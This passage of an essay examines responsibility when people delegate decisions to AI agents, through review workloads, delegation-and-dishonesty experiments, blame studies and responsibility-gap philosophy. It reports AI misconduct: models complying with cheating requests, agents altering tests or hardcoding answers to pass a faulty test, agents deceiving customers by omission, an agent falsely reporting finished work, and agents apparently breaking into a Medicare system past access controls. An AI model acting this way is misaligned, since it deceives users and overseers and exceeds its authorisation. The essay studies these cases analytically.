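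Suppose a company's agents produce 200 decisions an hour, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check one properly, or 20 an hour. If company rules require the reviewer to sign all 200, each gets 18 seconds. The reviewer keeps formal authority over every decision but has real authority over few of them. To check every decision properly, the company would need ten reviewers working without breaks.

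Romanchuk and Bondar argue from definitions, without measurements, that past some threshold review stops working and becomes a ritual. This is probably too strong, since 18 seconds is long enough to notice that a café has ordered 200 cases of milk. It is also too quick to say that nobody is responsible, because somebody with the authority to do so decided to give one reviewer 200 decisions an hour, and had enough time to calculate how long that left for each one.

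Romanchuk and Bondar partly accept this in their own remedies. A company can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or let the system act alone and accept liability for the results. The first option would cut this company's agent output by 90%, so most companies will look for one that sacrifices less output.

**Sampling.** The reviewer could check 20 random decisions an hour and let the rest through. If 2% of decisions are bad, an eight-hour day with 1,600 decisions would include 32 bad ones. The reviewer would see about three of them and have a 96% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98^160). Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that something is wrong with the system, but it would miss most individual mistakes, so it suits decisions that the company can reverse.

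Narrowing an agent's authority, for example by lowering its spending limit, reduces the harm it can do alone. But if requests above the limit go to the reviewer, lowering it makes the queue longer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. The company has to refuse some requests outright, or set the limit high enough that only about 20 an hour exceed it. Approving an exception should also not change the limit for later requests. In *Provable Authority*, a person's approval of one large payment leaves the agent's ordinary limits unchanged.

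Suppose a second program checks every decision, catching 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It would flag about 13 decisions an hour, and the reviewer would have time to check those and sample seven others. About one bad decision would get through every two and a half hours, compared with nine in the same period under sampling alone.

Romanchuk and Bondar object that adding automated checks makes review worse, because reviewers look at the passed tests instead of the work. That is plausible when a reviewer must still sign everything, but it is less of a problem when the program chooses which decisions the reviewer sees, if someone answers for its error rate. The bigger risk is that the checker misses the same things as the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly judged a message to be fraudulent, but both had relied on the account that the message said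 an attacker had taken over. Their agreement therefore added little, as with the two Patriot batteries that the same interference may have misled.

### What logs cannot settle

An approval looks the same in a log whether or not the reviewer read what they were approving. Timestamps can expose some careless reviewing, since nobody can carefully check two hundred requests in an hour, but a three-minute gap does not show that the reviewer was careful. Logs also need to come from the gateway or another independent system, because an agent can wrongly report that it has finished a task, as Ash did.

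Even a perfect log mostly shows whether an agent had permission to act. If Alice's sub-agent had spent exactly $10,000 on shares in a company that collapsed the next day, every record would show that it had stayed within its authority. Any claim Alice had against the provider would depend on whether it should have known that its agents chose investments badly. The evidence would be in test results, earlier complaints and whatever the provider told her when she signed up.

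Shapira and colleagues had a nearly ideal record of what happened to Ash's email, including the conversations that led to it, but they still could not say who was at fault. They list the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers who let agents run any command, and the company that trained the model. A court choosing among them would have to decide what each could have foreseen and what precautions each could reasonably have been expected to take.

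## Experiments on people who delegate and people who blame

A signed grant of authority records a person's instructions to an agent, but not what they hoped it would do. Someone who wants a dishonest result may be able to get it without explicitly asking for it. Psychologists and economists have tested how people behave when a machine acts for them, and whom others blame when a shared decision goes wrong.

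### Rolling dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 American adults either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to report them. The second study had 801 adults, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The results were almost the same in both.

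| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six faces | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Chose honest, sometimes inflated or always-six reports as training data | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

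Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's desire to keep thinking of themselves as honest, which makes it harder to cheat explicitly. To cheat by writing rules, they have to tell the program to lie, for example by reporting a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit without spelling out the lie. They can also do this in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

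The 15% figure probably overstates the dial's effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose the middle setting as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. The result for training examples is more convincing, because a separate group correctly predicted how a program trained on each set of examples would behave.

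Even among people who wrote explicit rules for the machine, a quarter cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this gap. Having a machine make the false report seems to make cheating easier, even for people who must state the lie explicitly in their instructions.

### What the agents did with the requests

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted.

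A fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of whatever they declared going to the Red Cross. Here principals did want slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied than in what principals asked of them. When the principal wanted as much cheating as possible, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. In the dice study, 55 of the 390 principals wanted full cheating from the machine. At these rates, human agents would carry out 14 to 22 of those 55 requests and the models about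 52. Replacing human agents with these models would therefore have increased cheating even if no principal had become less honest.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. They tested a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. Each went either into the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. The flat ban in the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused after any of the six warnings, but in the die-roll task the other three mostly kept cheating unless the ban was in the user's message. A user who wants to cheat will not add the ban, so the deployer's software would have to add it.

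### Agents that nobody asked to cheat

Those four models date from 2023 and 2024, and current agents differ greatly from one another. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that identifies leap years. Four of its five tests were correct, but the fifth wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by altering the fifth test or by writing code that gave the wrong answer for 1900.

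The instructions said that the task would be accepted when every test passed, and that three earlier attempts had failed. The instructions banned changing the tests but did not mention special answers for particular inputs. In earlier work with the same models, agents cheated in 0% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model.

The new experiment put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three and added a fourth member, controlled by the researchers, to each team. When this teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when the teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did, and fell to 55.7% when the teammate said that it had left the test failing and explained why. The teammate influenced only models that cheated sometimes but not always. Telling the agents that a human auditor would read the team chat doubled the amount of discussion that their instructions prohibited.

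*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a similar spread in customer service. The agents had a business reason to deceive customers but no instruction to do so. In most kinds of service, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro deceived them much more widely. Many of the lies were omissions, such as not telling a customer about a vehicle recall.

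A deployer can therefore get dishonest results by setting a target and choosing the wrong model, even if nobody at the company asked for a lie. Some deployers will choose a dishonest model on purpose. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A company that has seen a model's test results can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen the model's dishonesty.

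### Delegating to escape blame

Economists had already found that people who hand an unfair decision to another person are punished less for it, and that some delegate for this reason. It is less clear whether delegating to a machine also reduces punishment.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had people solve logic puzzles under time pressure. Each person then chose whether their own score or an agent's would count, and a poor score cost a third player money. The agent was another participant for some people and an algorithm for others. When players could punish or reward each other afterwards, people who delegated to the algorithm escaped punishment more easily. But according to the preprint, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants did not seem to expect this, and they delegated to algorithms no more often than to people.

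The second dice study supports the same conclusion. The researchers had expected more participants to use the program when the instructions could be vague, but about half used it regardless of how they had to instruct it. People took advantage of the excuse that vague instructions gave them, but they did not delegate in order to get it.

Two larger experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, found the opposite. People facing a real moral decision delegated it significantly more often to an AI than to a person. They also tended to adjust their beliefs about the AI's abilities in ways that justified delegating. This might explain the conflicting results, since people can more easily persuade themselves that an unfamiliar AI is a good judge than that a puzzle-solving program is.

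People who share a decision with a machine may not feel less responsible. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) used a game in which two players jointly decide how to divide money with someone else. They reported that having a machine as the other player strongly affected how responsible people felt. The journal version, published under the same title (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019), reported no effect on responsibility or guilt. Both versions found little change in what people chose. The effect on responsibility is not a sound basis for policy because it disappeared between versions of the same paper.

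Responsibility can also be spread among the people who train a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) used participants' choices to train an algorithm that would make moral decisions. Participants chose more selfishly when their own choices were only a small part of the training data. Large AI models learn from huge numbers of people, so few of them can feel that their own contribution matters.

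Relying on an AI does not always protect people from punishment, and delegating a decision can make others treat them worse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants with real money at stake punished selfish people about equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a person. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports that borrowers in a lending game were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm. The borrowers' explanation was that the lender had made too little effort. Lenders were nevertheless more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

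### When the driver and the car both fail

The best-known experiments on shared control, published in 2020, asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, and it made little difference whether the backup was a person or a machine.

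In other crashes, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, as happened in Tempe. For these crashes, the 786 people in the first study rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. A machine acting as main driver scored 57 when its backup was a person and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

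The gap was smaller in later versions, at about 11 points when 375 people read realistic news articles about the crashes and under 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 did. The smaller gap is statistically reliable but would probably not decide many cases. The representative sample also most resembles a jury pool.

Other experiments have found that people blame machines more than humans. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes experiments in which people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if a human driver had. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, also found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. But these studies compared a machine's mistake with a human's, whereas in the 2020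 experiments both were at fault in the same crash. People seem to judge a machine more leniently when a person was there to catch its mistake.

This pattern depends on one party having to supervise the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 people to judge cases from driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two studies, people blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine.

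People may blame the person who was present even if that person could do little to prevent the harm. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone in its strict sense. Moral crumple zones may also exist in offices. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a worker more responsible for a bad outcome when the worker's teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

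In the second of the 2020 studies, the machine and its maker scored about 76 when the car drove alone and 60 when a human was the backup. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its share of the blame by keeping someone in the driver's seat, even if that person didn't make the car safer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act removes some of this advantage by making a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself.

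The researchers behind the 2020 studies feared that juries would let carmakers off too lightly. The Key Largo jury put more of the fault on the driver but did not let Tesla off lightly, though one verdict cannot settle whether the fear was justified. The jury also had to make its percentages add up to 100, while people in the experiments rated each party separately. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which participants who blamed an AI more because it seemed human blamed the company less if they had to divide the blame, but not if they rated each party separately.

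### Radiologists who missed what the AI saw

In medicine, people may also be blamed for missing something the machine got right. In a study published in May 2025, 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The cases differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. When the AI had found it, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

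The radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed the problem too, according to the podcast Code & Cure. Jurors apparently concluded that a careful person would have seen a problem the AI found, but not that a problem the AI missed was impossible to see.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they learned how often the AI was wrong. They had good reason to, because only dismissals that harmed a patient reach court. If an AI flags 60 of 1,000 scans and 50 of those are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right.

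Bernstein's team then tested, with 282 new participants, whether it mattered how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, although the mistake was the same. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore why. A second review takes time and might improve care, but a hospital could also adopt it mainly to look better in court.

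Rejecting an AI's treatment advice can also look bad. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation and harms the patient. Legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase a physician's liability. The participants' judgments did not support this warning, and neither did those in a replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

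The replication included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults, and 248 German physicians, the profession from which German courts draw their experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated on a seven-point scale whether a careful physician could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated following it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated the two decisions similarly.

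Overruling the AI did not clearly make a physician safer in any of these situations. Physicians therefore have a reason to follow the software, much as Kentucky's judges may have had a reason to follow their recommendations. Most malpractice claims end before a jury verdict, so it is hard to say how actual juries would treat these physicians.

### Making people say what they want

The dice experiments are a good argument against controls like the profit dial. If a debt collection firm tells its agent to "maximise recovery", the agent might threaten debtors with lawsuits the firm does not intend to bring, and the manager who set the goal could be honestly surprised. If the software had asked beforehand whether the agent may make such threats, the manager would have had to allow or forbid them. Some managers would still allow them, as the quarter who wrote dishonest rules suggest, but there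 would be a record of who had done so.

The software should also add the ban itself, in terms specific to the task. The firm should test how its chosen model behaves when acting honestly means missing the target. People should be able to decline to delegate. In both the dice and the tax studies, 74% of principals said they would rather do the job themselves next time.

It is uncertain how much these measures would achieve in a real firm. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating at dice, and none risked losing a job or being prosecuted. Larger rewards might tempt more people to cheat, while the risk of punishment might deter them, so the rate of cheating in a firm could be higher or lower. The ranking of the conditions is more likely to hold there than the percentages, because managers with more to lose have more reason to want an excuse.

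Studies of imaginary cases have other weaknesses. Participants read a short account alone, while jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The accounts also tend to differ in several ways at once from one version to the next. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which concerns a legal decision, the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of what the AI did, how much authority the human had and whether the human could intervene, because they varied all three together.

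Companies that deploy agents could run a better experiment. The debt collection firm could randomly give half its managers a box for entering a goal and the other half a list of explicit choices, then have someone outside the firm check the agents' messages for false threats. The stakes would be real and the sample could be large, but a firm that found more false threats with the goal box would have to explain why it had kept using it.

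## Whether delegation can leave nobody responsible

A manager who tells a debt collection agent to maximise recovery has at least chosen a goal that could lead to false threats. Some philosophers argue that software can also cause harm that nobody chose, foresaw or could have stopped, so nobody is morally responsible for it. If they are right, clearer laws could settle who pays for such harm, but no inquiry would find anyone who deserves blame.

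### Matthias's argument

The best-known version of the argument is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that go on learning while in use. It has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough about what it will do.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
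3. The machine is not a responsible agent itself.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias mostly assumes the third step. His case for the second begins with how people normally divide responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because the manual explains what the machine will do. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. But Matthias argues that a manual can't explain what a machine will do if the machine rewrites its own rules.

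In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower learns passengers' habits by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait was not a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

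The argument depends on how much a person needs to know to be responsible. The manufacturer cannot predict which passenger will be stranded, but can predict that somebody will. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a particular error will be avoided. But statistical knowledge can be enough for blame. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway is to blame if a driver dies, even if they did not know which car they would hit, or whether they would hit one. Negligence law likewise requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. There is a real gap only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, or if the risk was known but reasonable to take. Such cases are far rarer than cases in which a machine does something its maker did not predict.

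### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a weapon that can make choices its programmers did not expect is what they set out to build.
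- The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice.
- The machine cannot be a fitting target of punishment unless it can suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for each death in it, because the enemy is owed at least that much respect. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unfair either to the people it kills, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who ordered its use, if the officer has to answer for something they could not control.

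Sparrow's conclusion covers fewer weapons than it seems to, because the responsibility gap arises only with machines that have something like aims of their own. He accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is still responsible, like one who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. He puts the weapons of 2007 in this group, and Patriot's automatic mode belongs there too.

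*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's idea of a killer robot makes no sense, because nothing could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer. They make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to be fully responsible. However, the comparison also counts against his claim that nobody would be responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight, and the judges did not have to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did.

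### Compensation without blame

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates compensation from punishment. Compensation is the easier problem, because legislators can use strict liability or an insurance fund to compensate victims even where a negligence claim would fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, much as Britain has done for crashes caused by automated cars.

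A victim can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. Danaher argues that people who suffer harm want to see a culpable person punished, and that many legal philosophers think they are right to want this. But a person deserves such punishment only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence. If a robot hurts someone and its makers are guilty of none of these, nobody deserves the punishment the victim wants. People may then seek retribution against the wrong target. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, people in a nearby city threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

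*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that the intuitions behind this desire are unreliable. If so, nobody suffers an injustice when the desire goes unmet. Scapegoating remains a danger, however, because people can want retribution even when they are wrong to want it. The experiments on shared driving suggest that the scapegoat would often be the human driver.

Strict liability also has limits as a way of preventing harm. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), which divides the responsibility gap into four, points out that a rich company may simply pay the damages, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

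| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to a forum | A government that relies on a private company's system |
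| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers who consider only the technical benefits of AI |

A case can have one of these gaps without the others. Judge Horne was plainly responsible for Eric Loomis's sentence, but he could not have explained how COMPAS reached its scores. Uber's managers seldom looked at the camera footage, which left a gap in active responsibility and is one reason to blame them for what followed.

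Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Large bureaucracies already spread decisions across so many people that none of them seems to be at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Making algorithms easier to explain would therefore solve only part of the problem. An expert's explanation months after a crash does not help a driver who had to predict the car's behaviour at the time. They propose designing the whole organisation for meaningful human control, a standard the Minab strike did not meet.

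### Blaming the decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use a system they knew to be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a commander who knows a weapon is unpredictable, sends it on a mission anyway, and can fairly be blamed when it kills civilians. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do.

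This reply works only when the risk was unreasonable, because knowing about a risk makes a person blameworthy only if they should not have taken it. Suppose a delivery company's human drivers kill ten people a year, and after careful testing it replaces them with software that kills two. The company knew that about two people would die each year, but it would be strange to blame its managers, since the alternative was ten deaths. If nobody was careless in building the software either, nobody is to blame for the two deaths, although everyone involved could foresee them.

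### Porter's account of delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that people may have neither control nor knowledge when the harm happens, but denies that this always excuses them. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits a child, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and then to drive.

Porter argues that someone who delegates to a system must answer for the results as if they had acted personally, because they gave up control on purpose and the system acts in their place with their authorisation. Merely setting events in motion would not make someone responsible. A person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder, because the fielders are not standing in for the organiser.

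Porter uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to cover the users who start the system, the regulators who approve it and the engineers who set its limits. A computer scientist whose discovery the engineers happened to use is not a principal.

A principal who has to answer for a harm does not necessarily deserve blame for it. Under Porter's test, principals escape blame only if they were not negligent, weighed moral questions such as who bears the risk, and had a purpose good enough to justify that risk. In Porter's main example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The car asks her to take over, but too late, and it hits the child. Nobody was clearly negligent, but Jacinta would still be to blame under the test if she used the car only for convenience.

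This is too strict. If the car is half as likely to hit a child as Jacinta would be at the wheel, blaming her for using it gives her a reason to drive herself. Porter answers that delegation exposes people to unfamiliar accidents that nobody can control. That is a good reason for regulators to set stricter standards for the car, but not a good reason to blame Jacinta. In Britain, she would be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drove itself.

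The idea that principals must answer for a harm survives this objection. It explains why Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators each owe the child's family an account of what they decided, even if none of them did wrong. Matthias could reply that he wanted more than an explanation. Porter partly concedes this, since she allows that there can be gaps in blame and denies only that they are gaps in responsibility.

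### Companies and volunteers

Another way to fill the gap is to blame the organisation. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI agent, and company rules allow release only if the tests were adequate, the monitoring works and the insurance is in place. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Tests adequate? | Monitoring works? | Insurance in place? | Own view on release |
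|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules allow release |

The company releases the agent although every director thinks it should not. If the agent then harms someone, each director can truthfully say they thought it was not ready. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued, partly from cases like this, that a group can form its own judgements and be responsible for them.

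A company is a suitable target for some forms of blame. It can explain itself, apologise, pay and change its procedures. It cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision may bear the cost of a fine. Blaming the company does not clear the directors, who could simply have asked one another whether anyone actually wanted to release the agent. Corporate responsibility is most useful when it is added to individual blame or when no individual is to blame, but it does harm when managers use it to avoid blame themselves.

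In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone taking a prestigious office could volunteer in advance to be responsible for what the machines do, even if nothing else connected them to those acts. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's mistake does something similar.

The officer's consent partly answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming them would be unfair. By agreeing, a person can take on a duty to explain, pay or resign. But agreeing cannot make them guilty of something they neither did nor could have prevented, just as offering to serve a murderer's sentence would not make an innocent person a murderer. Even a well-paid officer would also be in a moral crumple zone if they had no power to stop the machines.

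### Living with a gap

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they think the absence of blame can be harmless. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their view, society has to reduce the total risk from a technology and keep the risk to each person as low as feasible. If it does both, the absence of anyone to blame is not a further wrong.

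This seems right about the delivery company's two deaths, as long as the risk does not fall mainly on one neighbourhood. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges but not for AI, and that if experts set the standards, they may find that their own profession did nothing wrong. This objection is strong, but it concerns who should set the standard, and a legislature could do that, as Britain's Parliament is doing for cars.

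Danaher has since argued that a responsibility gap can even be welcome, because delegating a tragic choice may spare people some of the guilt of making it. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who will die without it could be relieved to let software choose. But somebody has to decide how the software ranks patients, so delegation moves the choice to that person, who would at least have more time and could consult the public before an emergency.

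### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to show mathematically that a responsibility gap is sometimes unavoidable. They model a network of people and AI agents that influence one another. Their theorem applies to loops containing at least one person and one AI agent, as when a physician reviews an AI's recommendation and feeds the result back to a diagnostic model.

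Each AI has two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Its "compound autonomy" is the product of the two scores, so an AI that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for allocating responsibility for an outcome:

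- Only those whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can be larger than the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one person or agent has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

They also assume that each AI behaves partly as its human would want and partly according to its own policy, that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent and nobody else can, and that the loop settles into one stable pattern.

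Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI in the loop. The crucial step in the proof is that no member of the loop can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of responsibility in a loop of n members therefore add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.72, each member can have at most 28% of the responsibility. Together they can have at most 84%, so at least 16% belongs to nobody.

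The crucial step is wrong. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a crash and no crash, and both depend only on the loop, so the limit should apply to both. With Λ at 0.72, each member could then assign a probability of at most 28% to a crash and at most 28% to no crash, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat ignorance of what an AI is thinking as an inability to judge how likely an outcome is. A trader who cannot follow an agent's reasoning may still know that the agent loses money on most days.

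Correcting that step would not make the conclusion sound, because the foresight condition is a poor measure of responsibility. Someone who loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger has a one-in-six chance of killing them. Under the condition, the shooter can have at most 17% of the responsibility for the death, and the other 83% belongs to nobody. This case involves no AI or loop, so the theorem's conditions can conflict without either. The claim that a full allocation always exists below the threshold has the same weakness, since it assumes that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100%.

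Real institutions also hold several parties fully responsible for the same harm, rather than dividing a fixed quantity of responsibility among them. Two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty. When two companies cause a single, indivisible injury, many courts can make either one pay for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole.

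The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, because a larger loop has more shares to add up. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which a larger group makes it harder to find anyone to blame.

None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. An imaginary hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 and a trading system has 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667, while an example from government has no loop. When the researchers raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.70, however, 10% of the responsibility goes unassigned. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated networks, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

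The paper is more useful for describing a choice between limiting autonomy, relaxing the link between responsibility and individual foresight, and leaving some responsibility unassigned. Strict liability relaxes that link for compensation, while Simpson and Müller would leave some blame unassigned. Organisations already face this choice and can make it without a theorem.

### Robodebt and the Medicare breach

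Robodebt does not fit Matthias's argument, though it can look like a responsibility gap because hardly anyone has faced a penalty for it. Averaging a year's income is simple arithmetic, and officials could work out beforehand which recipients it would wrong. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the method, and two officials deliberately misled others about the scheme.

Someone is to blame here on any theory that allows for blame at all. By Porter's test, the ministers and senior officials who authorised the scheme have to answer for every false debt. They are also to blame for the debts, because recovering money that people did not owe cannot justify putting those people at risk. Some junior staff may have a fair excuse, but that does not shift their share of the blame to the computer. The real gaps were in public accountability, because the tribunal decisions remained unpublished, and in active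 responsibility, because people who should have asked whether the scheme was lawful did not.

The Medicare breach comes closer to a real gap in responsibility, because OpenAI had asked its agents only for research on medical spending, and nobody appears to have wanted a break-in. Blame depends on the precautions staff took. If earlier tests had shown agents getting past access controls, and staff still gave these agents open access to the internet, running them was careless. If staff had tested the agents thoroughly, restricted their access and monitored them, and the agents had still found a way in that no expert would have predicted, nobody would deserve blame for the intrusion. OpenAI holds most of the evidence about which of these happened, so it should have to produce that evidence before anyone accepts that there is a gap.

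Even in the innocent version, the people who ran the test would owe Australia an explanation. Porter would ask whether the test was important enough to justify a risk to an agency that had not agreed to it and gained nothing from the test. A strict liability rule could make OpenAI pay for the investigation without settling whether the risk was justified.

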